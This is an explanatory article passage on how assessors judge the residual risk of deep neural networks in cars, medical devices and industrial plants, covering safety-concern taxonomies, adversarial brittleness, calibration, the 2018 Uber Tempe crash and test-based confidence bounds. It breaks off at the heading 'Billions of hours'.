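# Safety concerns about deep neural networks in cars, medical devices and industrial plants

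## Neural networks inside machines that can injure people

A deep neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Engineers set those numbers by running a training procedure over examples. This method suits tasks for which no one can write down the rule, such as recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image regardless of clothing or posture. Most people encounter neural networks in smart speakers or translation programs, where a wrong output is a nuisance, but it can injure someone in a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software reads sensors and drives physical actuators. Examples include cars, insulin pumps and chemical reactors.

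Before a neural network goes into a car, medical device or industrial plant, an assessor has to decide whether to allow it. The assessor may work for the manufacturer, a certification body or a government agency. By then, the developers have tested the network and fixed the faults they found, and the assessor needs to know how much risk remains. Some engineers have written that nobody can determine this.

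### Training and testing a pedestrian detector

Take a camera network that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake for them without waiting for the driver. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, use this case, and their account of training is the standard one. (All four worked at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier.)

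The developers record a large number of camera images, and people draw a box around every pedestrian in them. Write x for an image and y for its label, here the boxes. Given x, the network returns a probability for each possible y, and these probabilities depend on its adjustable numbers, θ. Training searches for the θ that makes the labels people actually drew as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as making a quantity called the loss function small:

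L(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x, θ)

where the sum runs over all the labelled images. Suppose one patch of an image does contain a pedestrian. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the patch adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms); if it gives 0.01, the patch adds 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent works out which way each adjustable number would have to move for the loss to fall, moves them all slightly, and starts again with more images.

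A network can learn to use any regularity in the pixels that lowers the loss, including ones that no person would rely on, because training does not specify features such as legs or coats. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, mentions a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but turned out to depend on the snow behind the bears.

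A network can also do well on its training images by fitting their incidental details, so developers hold some labelled images back. They use one portion, the validation set, to make choices during development, and should leave another, the test set, alone until the end. The share of pedestrians that the finished network misses in the test set is then an estimate of the share it will miss on the road. The estimate is good only if the training images, the test images and the images the car meets later are all independent draws from the same distribution, a condition that Willers and colleagues take from statistical learning theory. Results from a test set recorded in one city in summer are therefore weak evidence of how the network will perform in another city in January.

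A second weakness is that the usual scores count every pedestrian equally. Missing a person 500 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h counts as much as missing a person directly in front of the bumper, although the first error will almost certainly hurt nobody. Determining which misses matter requires looking at the rest of the car.

### From camera to brake

An autonomous machine typically has sensors, decision and control logic, communications between the parts, and actuators. These parts form a loop, because an action such as braking changes what the sensors record next. In automatic emergency braking, the camera sends a frame to the network, which returns boxes around the objects it detects, each with a probability. Tracking software joins the boxes from successive frames into one moving object, and other software uses distance and closing speed to compute whether a collision is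 imminent. In the United States, a May 2024 rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, requires the system to then warn the driver, apply the brakes if she has not done so, and add force if she brakes too weakly.

When a car's neural network fails to detect a pedestrian, the error can be harmless or deadly depending on how long it lasts. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, or a little under half a metre between frames if its camera takes 30 frames a second. If the network misses the pedestrian in one frame, the tracker can bridge the gap by assuming she is still there. If it misses her for a full second, the car travels 14 metres in which it could have been braking.

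The detector can also report a pedestrian who is not there. Truck drivers have complained that the shadow of an overpass set off emergency braking, according to Land Line's report *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026), and a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks began with 18 complaints of braking when there was no obstacle. Some of those trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. The danger is the same whether or not the braking system uses a neural network.

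When an emergency braking system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, as she would in a car without the system. An imperfect system can therefore still be worth fitting. NHTSA cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that pedestrian braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent, which means most still happen. Braking for a shadow, however, creates a danger that did not exist before. In a car with no driver, missing a pedestrian is also harder to excuse, because nobody is there to brake instead.

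### Hazard, risk and the operational design domain

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. Harm is the injury itself. A hazard is a state of the machine that can lead to injury, such as a car failing to brake for a person, even if the person jumps clear. Risk combines how often the dangerous situation arises with how bad the outcome is. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Bosch, gives the usual formula as exposure times severity. Engineers therefore can't ignore a hazard just because it is rare. On a made-up severity scale, a hazard that arises once in a million hours with severity 100 carries the same risk as one that arises once in 10,000 hours with severity 1.

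The car industry adds a third factor, controllability, which is the chance that someone can still avert the harm. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) applies all three factors to networks in driving. It rates a perception output that arrives too late for the car to brake as uncontrollable, because no driver could take over in time. It rates false obstacles as more controllable, because the driver may be able to regain control.

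In machine learning, "risk" means the average loss over the data. This average reflects exposure, because common scenes supply more images, but it does not reflect severity unless developers deliberately weight the examples by it. A network can therefore have a low risk in the machine-learning sense and a high risk in the safety assessor's sense.

The risk that remains after all safety measures is called residual risk in the standards. It is never zero, and the standards do not require it to be. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise in a car when no part is broken, requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk. Bounding the residual risk means stating an upper limit and giving reasons to believe the true risk is below it. The limit can be far above the true risk and still be useful if it is low enough for the decision at hand.

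Any such ceiling holds only under stated conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed for: places, weather and speeds for a car, patients for a medical device, process states for a plant. A driving system's domain might be freeways by day in good weather. Shrinking the domain is often the cheapest way to reduce risk, but it can exclude the conditions where the system is most needed. In the United States, 6,272 pedestrians died in motor vehicle crashes in 2019, and according to NHTSA, 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. An emergency braking system designed only for daytime would be easier to assess, but it would not address most pedestrian deaths.

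The 2024 rule therefore requires cars to pass pedestrian tests in darkness. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, citing tests in which current systems had trouble at high speeds and in low light (CollisionWeek, *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline*, 2026).

### Where the claim comes from

Safety assessors have to contend with the claim that no argument or experiment can put an upper limit on the remaining risk of a neural network in a machine that can injure people. The claim is recent, and its wording has become stronger over time.

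In January 2020 Willers and colleagues gave "safety concerns" as the main reason autonomous machines did not yet use deep learning on a large scale. They used the term to mean, roughly, underlying issues that either cause dangerous weaknesses or make safety hard to assess. They listed nine concerns, with remedies for each, and wrote that it was still an open question when a concern has been sufficiently addressed.

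A year later, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) surveyed such remedies in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, which had some forty authors from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. They concluded that neither the methods they had reviewed nor future extensions of them would produce safe systems by themselves, because complex real-world settings are difficult to quantify. They wrote that developers would also need practical experience with the methods, evidence from that experience, and a tight safety argument based on the evidence, which implies that they expected such an argument to be possible.

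In 2022, the survey became a chapter of the Springer book *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*. The 2021 abstract had said only that machines with neural networks were likely to suffer from safety concerns. The abstract of *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2022) defined these concerns as properties that preclude deployment because "no argument or experimental setup can help to assess the remaining risk". It also named industrial plant control alongside health care and driving. The chapter kept the survey's closing discussion, which calls for a safety argument.

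The sentence was probably not meant as flatly as it reads. Stephanie Abrecht, who co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the 2021 survey, wrote with colleagues in 2023 that organising the work around safety concerns helps to demonstrate the absence of unreasonable residual risk. The charitable interpretation is that a concern blocks assessment only until someone deals with it. However, the difficulty the sentence points to doesn't depend on the intended meaning.

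Neural networks are already in use despite these properties, so the other half of the claim, that the properties preclude deployment, is wrong in practice. By 2023 the Bosch authors themselves called networks widely used in automated driving. Land Line reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in November 2026 that emergency braking was standard on almost all light-duty vehicles, though that includes systems without a neural network. The National Academies describe an early integration of machine learning into safety-critical systems, and list health care, manufacturing and infrastructure among the fields that engineers are entering. They say that a medical imaging system trained on one hospital's patients is frequently used at another hospital with a very different mix of patients, and that this is a problem. This is a weaker example than a pump would be, because an imaging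 system doesn't control an actuator. Since manufacturers did not wait for the dispute to end, assessors now have to decide on what grounds a network may be used.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that nobody can limit a neural network's uncertainty combines complaints that need different answers. In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban separately lists two of them, that there are too many possible inputs to test and that formal verification is impossible or does not scale. He concluded that the rest of the machine should contain the uncertainty, not that nobody can limit it.

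In its mildest form, the concern is that no feasible amount of testing can confirm the very low failure rates that society demands. Many dangerous situations are so rare that encountering them by chance would take what Willers and colleagues call a practically impossible amount of driving. Staging them on a track does not solve the problem, because a test set with staged scenes added no longer has the same distribution as the road, and the score no longer estimates the failure rate there. Staging also requires knowing beforehand which scenes are hard. For a network, the difficulty lies in pixel values, so a street that looks unremarkable to a person may be a hard one.

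The claim that affordable testing cannot show a neural network to be safe enough could be refuted by an affordable test that uses inputs representative of actual use and puts an upper bound on the failure rate below the required limit. Evidence that a radar or a driver catches some of the network's errors would also help refute it, because the network would not have to meet that limit alone. The claim depends on both the failure rate that testing can demonstrate and the limit required, so it could be true of a driverless car and false of a machine with a less strict limit.

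A proof about a neural network needs an exact specification of what is to be proved, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Abrecht and colleagues use a single intersection as an example. A description for planning lists lights, signs, lanes, road users and their combinations. A description for a camera must also include illumination, weather, colour and texture. At the level of pixels the possibilities are practically infinite, so any written description of the domain remains coarse. Road users can also change. When electric scooters arrived, many datasets contained none, and a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians.

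Developers use training examples in place of a written specification, and the National Academies note that these examples are always incomplete. Proofs exist for narrow statements, such as that changing an image by less than a fixed amount does not change the output, but the methods do not scale to large networks. Refuting the concern that these networks cannot be proven safe would require a complete specification of the dangerous cases in a stated domain and a proof that a network of useful size meets it. This seems a remote prospect for city streets, but less so for an industrial robot, whose surroundings can be reasonably predictable. An engineer might also avoid having to define hazards such as pedestrians by proving that another component prevents the harm whatever the network outputs.

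Taken literally, the 2022 sentence makes the no-bound claim, which is that testing and argument together do not give even a loose upper bound on how often a network fails. This claim is much stronger than the other two, and a person can accept both of them and reject it. One defensible bound would refute it, provided the assessor could check the assumptions behind the number. For example, it would be enough to demonstrate that a network misses fewer than one in a thousand pedestrians. That would not refute the testing claim, because no one would license a driverless car on that figure.

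The claim that errors cannot be bounded is strong because of its proviso about assumptions. The National Academies find that the validity of learned components rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, in particular that the data cover all the important ways in which new situations will differ from old ones. If the test set lacks a kind of scene, an error ceiling computed from it applies only to conditions easier than those the car will drive in. The same report nevertheless holds that redesign could close this gap, by requiring components to meet verified levels of accuracy across their whole domain.

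Others proceed as if a bound were available. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to validate that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep checking that estimate in the field. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) proposes to measure the whole system's remaining risk by sampling scenarios, then to reduce it continually by retraining on rare dangerous events. Neither refutes the no-bound claim, because a standard can require something nobody is able to deliver, and sampling measures risk only within the set of scenarios it draws from. But both continue to assess or reduce risk over time, and an assumption that nobody can check at installation may become checkable after a year of use. The no-bound claim could therefore be true of a machine when the assessor approves it and false later.

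## Telling a safety concern from an ordinary error

Engineers use the term "safety concern" for an underlying property of a network, its data or its evaluation that produces hazardous weaknesses or hides them from the assessor. Assessors need a list of these concerns before they can judge how much risk remains in the network. A list of wrong outputs would be of little use, because every detector produces some and many are harmless. For example, tracking software can bridge a single missed frame. The errors to worry about are those caused by a safety concern, because the network will make them again whenever the same situation returns.

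### How a missed stop sign becomes a hazard

Car makers have long had a standard for faults in electronic systems, ISO 26262. But a network can miss a stop sign even when every part of the car works as intended, and ISO 21448 covers such cases. Neither standard explicitly mentions neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. Abrecht and colleagues therefore added safety concerns to the start of the causal chain in ISO 21448, and illustrated the result with a car that should stop at an intersection.

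In their example, the concern is brittleness, meaning that a network's output can change a great deal when the image changes in a way that makes no difference to a person. Brittleness gives the sign detector a functional insufficiency, a weakness in a fault-free system that shows only under certain conditions. The triggering condition is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker has computed to mislead networks. When someone puts the patch in the scene, the detector produces a wrong output by missing the stop sign. The car then drives on into the intersection, which is the hazardous behaviour.

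A network's mistake does not always lead to a hazard. Abrecht and colleagues also imagine a new design of stop sign that was not in the training images. If the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception* (2020), Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, who worked at the car-parts supplier Valeo and at Volkswagen, call the network's mistake an error and the malfunction of the whole car a failure. Failures ultimately matter because an assessor approves the whole machine, but a network's developers can usually measure only errors.

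Engineers start from the cause because different causes can produce the same wrong output. If a detector misses a stop sign because of a patch, it may need training on manipulated images, or a second type of sensor to check the camera. It needs pictures of the new design if it missed the sign because the design is new. Developers can't tell which remedy to apply from a test log that records only "stop sign missed" in both cases.

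Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern as a source of functional insufficiencies only, while the earlier definition by Willers and colleagues also includes whatever hides the danger. The earlier definition seems better, because the 2023 list still contains problems that cause no misses. For instance, if test images leak into training, the network may perform no worse, but its test score will be too high.

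### Two detectors with the same score

An idealised example shows how much the cause of an error can matter. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 1 frame in 1,000, and a car brakes if its detector finds the pedestrian in at least one of ten frames. The car fails to brake only when the detector misses her in all ten. If the first detector's misses are independent, like separate rolls of a die, the probability of that is

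(1/1,000)^10 = 10^−30

which for practical purposes is never. The second detector works perfectly in 999 encounters out of 1,000, and in the remaining one it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames. Its car fails to brake in 10^−3 of encounters.

In a test with 10,000 encounters, or 100,000 frames, two detectors each miss about 100 frames and score 99.9 percent. The first detector's misses are scattered over about 100 encounters, while the second's all fall in about 10. Grouping the frames by encounter shows this difference, but a score that counts every frame separately hides it.

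Real detectors presumably lie somewhere in between. Write p for the share of frames a detector misses, and c for the share of those misses that fall in encounters it misses from start to finish. If the other misses are independent, the car fails to brake in a share of encounters of roughly

P ≈ c·p + ((1 − c)·p)^10

If p is 1 in 1,000 and c is 1 percent, the first term is 10^−5 and the second is below 10^−30, so the clustered misses cause almost all of the danger. Removing half of the scattered misses would nearly halve the developers' published error rate but have almost no effect on how often the car fails to brake.

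Misses cluster because the frames of one encounter are so similar. The pedestrian wears the same coat under the same street lamp in all ten frames, and if her coat is the triggering condition, waiting for the next frame doesn't help. Abrecht and colleagues describe a related problem, underspecification, in which two trained networks can do equally well on their loss functions and still have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. An assessor who compares them by average accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

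### From nine concerns to fourteen

Based on discussions with safety experts and engineers, Abrecht and colleagues expanded the nine concerns from 2020 to fourteen and sorted them by origin.

| Group | Concern | Relation to the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Open world | Nobody can specify the operational design domain in full detail | Split from "data do not approximate the real world" |
| Open world | The data leave out parts of that domain | Split from the same entry |
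| Open world | The world changes over time | Unchanged |
| Data | Test data leak into development | Unchanged |
| Data | People or software label the data badly | Unchanged |
| Data | The data are biased | Split from "data do not approximate the real world" |
| Data | The data come from other sensors, places or simulations than the car will meet | Split from the same entry |
| Network | Choices made in building the network have side effects | New |
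| Network | The network's estimates of its own uncertainty are unreliable | Extended |
| Network | The network is brittle | Unchanged |
| Network | People cannot follow how it reaches its outputs | Unchanged |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and trained network diverge | New |
| Evaluation | Scores ignore safety | Extended |
| Evaluation | Behaviour in rare cases is unknown | Unchanged |

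The groups partly serve to divide the work, since data engineers can work on labels while test engineers work on scores. They also separate concerns specific to deep learning from more general ones. Abrecht and colleagues regard the open-world and evaluation concerns as problems for any component of an automated car, even one without a neural network. Replacing the network with hand-written rules would therefore not remove them.

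Several of the data concerns are mundane, but they can undermine every later piece of evidence. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so if one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the test partly measures what the network has memorized. Cityscapes, a collection of street images, avoids this by assigning each city to only one set. Information from the test set can also leak gradually, when developers check every new version against the same test set and end up choosing the version that suits those particular images.

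Labels can be wrong because the labelling task is ambiguous. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, studied a network that finds the track in front of a driverless regional train. One person labelling the images might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track bed. The researchers worry more about systematic mistakes of this kind than about random slips, because networks have learned well from data with random label errors but can learn to repeat a consistent mistake. If the test labels contained the same mistake, the network's wrong answer would be scored as correct.

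One of the two new entries concerns choices made in building the network, because the 2020 list had treated the training process as a black box. Training on manipulated images to make a network less vulnerable to attack may make it worse on ordinary images or on some natural disturbances. Adding pictures of rare situations may reduce accuracy on common ones. Abrecht and colleagues want developers to justify such choices with evidence about the side effects. This is reasonable, but it assumes that developers thought to measure the right ones.

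The other new entry covers gaps between what the developers intend, what they specify and what the trained network does. Abrecht and colleagues added it because a network's behaviour emerges from training rather than being programmed from a specification. Systems, safety and machine-learning engineers therefore have to check together that this behaviour matches what the developers intended.

### Brittleness, distribution shift and overconfidence

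Brittleness has a fairly simple mathematical source, at least in part. For small changes to an image, a network's score for "stop sign" behaves much like a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose there are a million values with weights of about 0.001 each, positive or negative, and someone alters every value by 0.01, which is too little for a person to notice. If the alterations are random, they mostly cancel, and the score moves by something like 0.01. If an attacker matches the direction of each alteration to the sign of its weight, they all add up:

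1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

The attacker has moved the score a thousand times as far as random noise of the same size would. This is why *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* suggests that the vulnerability may not be due to poor training alone.

Large or accidental changes can also have such effects. In a 2017 experiment that Abrecht and colleagues cite, researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and a network then identified the monkey as a person, presumably because guitars in its training images had mostly appeared with people. Changes in light, weather and sensor noise can also change a network's output. So can small differences between consecutive video frames, which can make a detector report an object only intermittently. In the two-detector example, this flicker would be close to the harmless case, while a patch on a sign is close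 to the dangerous one because it is there in every frame.

Patches also make attacks practical. Willers and colleagues note that altering individual pixels requires access to the car's electronics, whereas anyone can put a sticker on a sign and affect every car that passes. In 2020 they described three families of defence that other researchers had broken soon after publication, and only two approaches that the field somewhat accepted. One trains the network on the most damaging altered images the developers can find, but they can't be sure they have found the worst. The other provides a mathematical guarantee, but training takes much longer. Attacks have continued, and one published in 2025 deceived traffic-light detectors.

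Whether an assessor should treat deliberate attacks as a safety concern depends on the machine. Schnitzer and colleagues left them out of their train study because, according to the system's risk analysis, the likelihood of an attack was negligible. They still required a written justification for the omission, approved by experts in safety, AI and railways.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was developed on and the data it receives in use, can raise the failure rate without any change in the network. For example, a detector might miss 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 10 percent at night. If 5 percent of the test images show night scenes, the test gives a miss rate of 1.45 percent. On a road where 40 percent of encounters happen at night, the same detector misses 4.6 percent. An assessor who knows the day and night rates can correct for this with arithmetic, but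 can't do so if the test set contains no night scenes, and is unlikely to if nobody labelled the scenes by time of day.

The arithmetic covers only a change in the mix of familiar conditions. Training doesn't ensure that the network will work well in a new condition, because gradient descent adjusts the function to fit the examples it has. Abrecht and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which a mismatch in weather strongly affected a network that estimates distance from images. Other shifts come from ageing sensors, a camera mounted at a different angle, or changes in fashion. The assessor should find out whether the mismatch is in the training data or the test data. Training on images that don't resemble the road may produce a bad network, which a good test can reveal, but a test can't measure how bad the network is if its own images don't resemble the road.

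This problem is especially serious with synthetic images, which developers need because real pictures of accidents are scarce. In the train study, Schnitzer and colleagues proposed comparing the network's performance on real and synthetic images. They did not consider equal performance sufficient, because the result depends on which images developers compare, so they also proposed comparing the patterns of activity inside the network. If real and synthetic images produce clearly different patterns, the synthetic images are questionable evidence even when the network performs equally well on both.

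Overconfidence would matter less if a network gave low probabilities whenever it was out of its depth, because the rest of the car could then rely on a radar or slow down. The probabilities usually come from a formula called softmax. The network computes a score z for each class on a fixed list, and the probability of class i is

p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j)

where the sum runs over all the classes. These probabilities always add up to 1. If the list consists of pedestrian, car and road, and a kangaroo appears, the three classes share the whole probability between them, with nothing left over for "none of these".

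A network can assign a higher probability to its leading class as an image becomes less like the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Far from the training data, the class scores of such a network can keep growing in proportion to the distance, and so can the gap between the two highest scores. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Willers and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that the probability can come arbitrarily close to 1.

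Overconfidence is milder near the training data and can be partly corrected. To measure it, developers sort a network's outputs into bins by stated probability and compare each bin with the share of correct answers. If a network assigns 95 percent to a thousand detections and 850 of them are right, the calibration error in that bin is 10 percentage points. Work from 2017 found that networks trained with the standard loss tend to be overconfident, and that a simple remedy is to divide all scores by one constant before applying softmax. However, a constant that works for familiar images doesn't stop the scores from growing elsewhere. Dividing by 2 reduces the gap of 10 to 5, but the network still assigns a probability of 99.3 percent to its answer for the kangaroo. Abrecht and colleagues report that calibration degrades on data unlike the training data, which is where the car would need it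 most. The measurement is also somewhat arbitrary, because the result depends heavily on how many bins the developers choose.

### Near and distant pedestrians

A network free of all these defects could still be optimised for the wrong goal, because the standard loss function and the usual scores give a pedestrian 500 metres away the same weight as one at the bumper. A car travelling at 30 km/h takes a minute to reach the distant pedestrian, so a detector running at 30 frames a second has 1,800 more chances to find her, but it has almost no more chances to find the near one.

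Willers and colleagues worry that counting harmless and dangerous misses equally makes networks look less safe than they are, since the harmless ones lower the score. It can also make networks look safer than they are. Suppose a test set contains 900 distant pedestrians and 100 near ones. Detector A misses 30 distant pedestrians and none of the near ones. Detector B misses 10 of each. B has the better average miss rate, at 2 percent against 3, but it is more dangerous because the car could hit the near pedestrians it misses.

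The remedy is to give each example a weight w that reflects how severe a mistake would be, and to minimise

L(θ) = − Σ w · log p(y | x, θ)

If a near pedestrian counts 100 times as much as a distant one, A's misses add up to 30 and B's to 1,010. Developers can achieve much the same effect in training by showing the network near pedestrians more often. The weights can also vary by type of mistake, since mistaking a bus for a truck rarely matters, while mistaking a person for road could kill her. The usual loss function for classification doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

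Choosing the factor of 100 requires a judgement about harm that no dataset contains. A large weight on rare cases can also reduce accuracy on everything else. Weighting helps with a known kind of severe mistake, but it can't help with clustered misses whose cause nobody has recognised, because there is no label by which to weight them.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with an automated driving system developed by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and a human operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the system's recordings. Its timeline lists the labels that the software assigned to the woman but not the computation behind them, so the crash cannot be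 attributed to a particular defect in a network. The timeline does show how unstable labels, combined with design decisions elsewhere in the car, can contribute to a crash.

The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car at 44 mph and about 110 metres away. The system first labelled her a vehicle, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. Over the next three seconds the label from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", the category for unknown objects. It changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds before impact, back to "other" at 1.5 and to "bicycle" again at 1.2.

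The software used the labels to predict where an object would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It refined the prediction with the object's earlier positions, but stopped using them whenever the label changed. As a result, for about four seconds the system tracked a woman walking towards the car's path but kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the neighbouring lane.

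Labelling the pedestrian correctly would have only partly fixed the problem. The NTSB wrote, in a passage quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The full report is slightly less categorical. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it might have predicted from her measured speed that she would cross if it had continuously labelled her a pedestrian.

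The system did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when there was no longer room to steer around her. Uber's engineers were concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had programmed the system to hold back braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no alert during that second. Then, 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because the design did not allow hard braking when that would only soften a collision, not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

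The one-second delay probably didn't determine whether the system could have stopped the car within its own limits. Those limits allowed it to brake at 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at full speed. The system also had to apply the brakes gradually, so it needed even longer. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the chance to avoid the collision had already passed while the label was changing, though braking earlier could still have reduced the speed of the impact.

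The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before the crash until the impact. An assessor who only looked for broken parts or counted detections would have missed the danger, which came from the interaction between the classifier and the path prediction. Changing labels are a fairly common weakness, and a tracker that keeps an object's history can tolerate them.

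Uber made that change afterwards. It also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and let the software predict that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the same encounter, the new software labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, avoiding the crash. This is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other encounters, because the engineers knew what had gone wrong in this one.

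The operator, who was the final safeguard, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, according to Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. It had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, and it restored that function after the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks and its ineffective oversight of operators among the contributing causes.

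### Ranking the concerns

An assessor with limited time will want to know which of the fourteen concerns matter most. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, from April 2026, tries to answer this with methods the car industry already uses. It starts from Sämann and colleagues' shorter list of five weaknesses in networks: lack of generalization, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. An implausible output would be a pedestrian floating in mid-air, and an inefficient network might produce its output too late. The paper rates each weakness as a source of accidents, by severity, exposure and controllability, and separately as an opening for attackers, by impact and feasibility.

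In the analysis of attacks, generalization and robustness are high risks in every scenario. Explainability and plausibility are medium risks, and efficiency is medium or low depending on the part of the system. The two methods don't always agree. Implausible outputs have a fairly low impact on safety but matter more for security, since an attacker could provoke them. Lack of explainability can hide weaknesses that cause crashes, though it doesn't cause crashes directly.

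The paper's three authors acknowledge that these ratings rest on their own judgement, not on accident data or a wider panel of experts. Even with better data, a general rating of a weakness would be of limited use for a particular machine. Unstable labels were deadly in Uber's car because of how the software predicted paths. The same classifier might have deserved a much lower rating in a car that remembered where objects had been.

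### Whether the list is complete

Anyone working from a list of safety concerns may miss one that isn't on it. Sämann and colleagues claimed that their five categories were comprehensive, which is plausible because the categories are so broad. They cover the effects of changes in the input, the network's inner workings, its output and the hardware it needs. But this breadth leaves out useful detail. "Lack of generalization" would include nearly every accident that an unfamiliar scene might cause, but knowing the category does not help anyone find those scenes.

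The more detailed Bosch list has already grown once, and Schnitzer and colleagues tell readers to add new concerns as they emerge. Only two of its fourteen entries were new, though, and four others came from splitting one old entry. The list deliberately covers only networks without feedback loops that interpret sensor data for automated driving and are trained largely on labelled examples. Abrecht and colleagues expect other challenges when a single network does everything from camera to steering. A network that controls an insulin pump would need a separate analysis.

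The gaps that matter are probably further along the chain, among the triggering conditions. An assessor can list "brittleness" without thinking of the particular reflection that triggers it. Schnitzer and colleagues faced this problem with the train's track detector. From the operational design domain, they derived six kinds of disturbance that the detector should withstand: sensor noise, difficult light, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and changes in geometry. They conceded that it is difficult to show that such a list is complete, so they added a requirement to search for unknown conditions that degrade performance and test the detector on any that are found. This is worth doing, but the search may find nothing because it was done poorly.

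Abrecht and colleagues reply that unknown conditions affect every automated vehicle, whether or not it uses a neural network, and that ISO 21448 already requires manufacturers to deal with them. This is a fair defence of using the list to organise work, and it would be foolish to leave a concern off because others may be missing. But it does not help determine the remaining risk, which depends on how often the conditions occur and how often the car fails in them. Schnitzer and colleagues state explicitly that addressing the concerns does not give an estimate of a system's probability of causing harm. The thresholds in their train study are still symbols that a team of experts must replace with numbers, and a detector could meet all of them without anyone knowing how often the train will hit something.

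## Bounding the failure rate by testing

The most direct way to find out how often a network fails is to run it many times and count the failures. An assessor can then use the count to compute a confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence, usually 95 percent. The calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to both a pedestrian detector and a whole car. But bounding the rate of the rarest and worst outcomes requires more trials than anyone can run.

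### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian in a share p of encounters, and each encounter is independent of the others. The probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. The confidence bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

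n ≈ 3/p

To show that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, an assessor therefore needs 3,000 encounters without a miss.

A test in which the detector misses can still support the claim, but it needs more encounters. When failures are rare, their number in n encounters follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = np. The chance of at most one failure is e^(−m) · (1 + m), and the chance of at most two is e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2). Setting these to 0.05 gives m = 4.74 and m = 6.30. The assessor needs about 4.74/p encounters if the detector fails once and 6.30/p if it fails twice, or 4,740 and 6,300 for the 1-in-1,000 claim.

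The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true miss rate were above the bound, a test record this good would occur at most one time in twenty. This is not the same as a 95 percent chance that the miss rate is below the bound, so an assessor who had good reason to expect a poor detector should still be doubtful after one good test.

Testing a few thousand encounters is affordable, though 3,000 frames from 300 encounters would not be an adequate substitute, because frames from the same encounter are so alike. The arithmetic therefore shows only that affordable tests can't confirm very low failure rates. The stronger claim, that tests can't establish even a loose bound, has to rest on doubts about the test's assumptions.

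### Billions of hours

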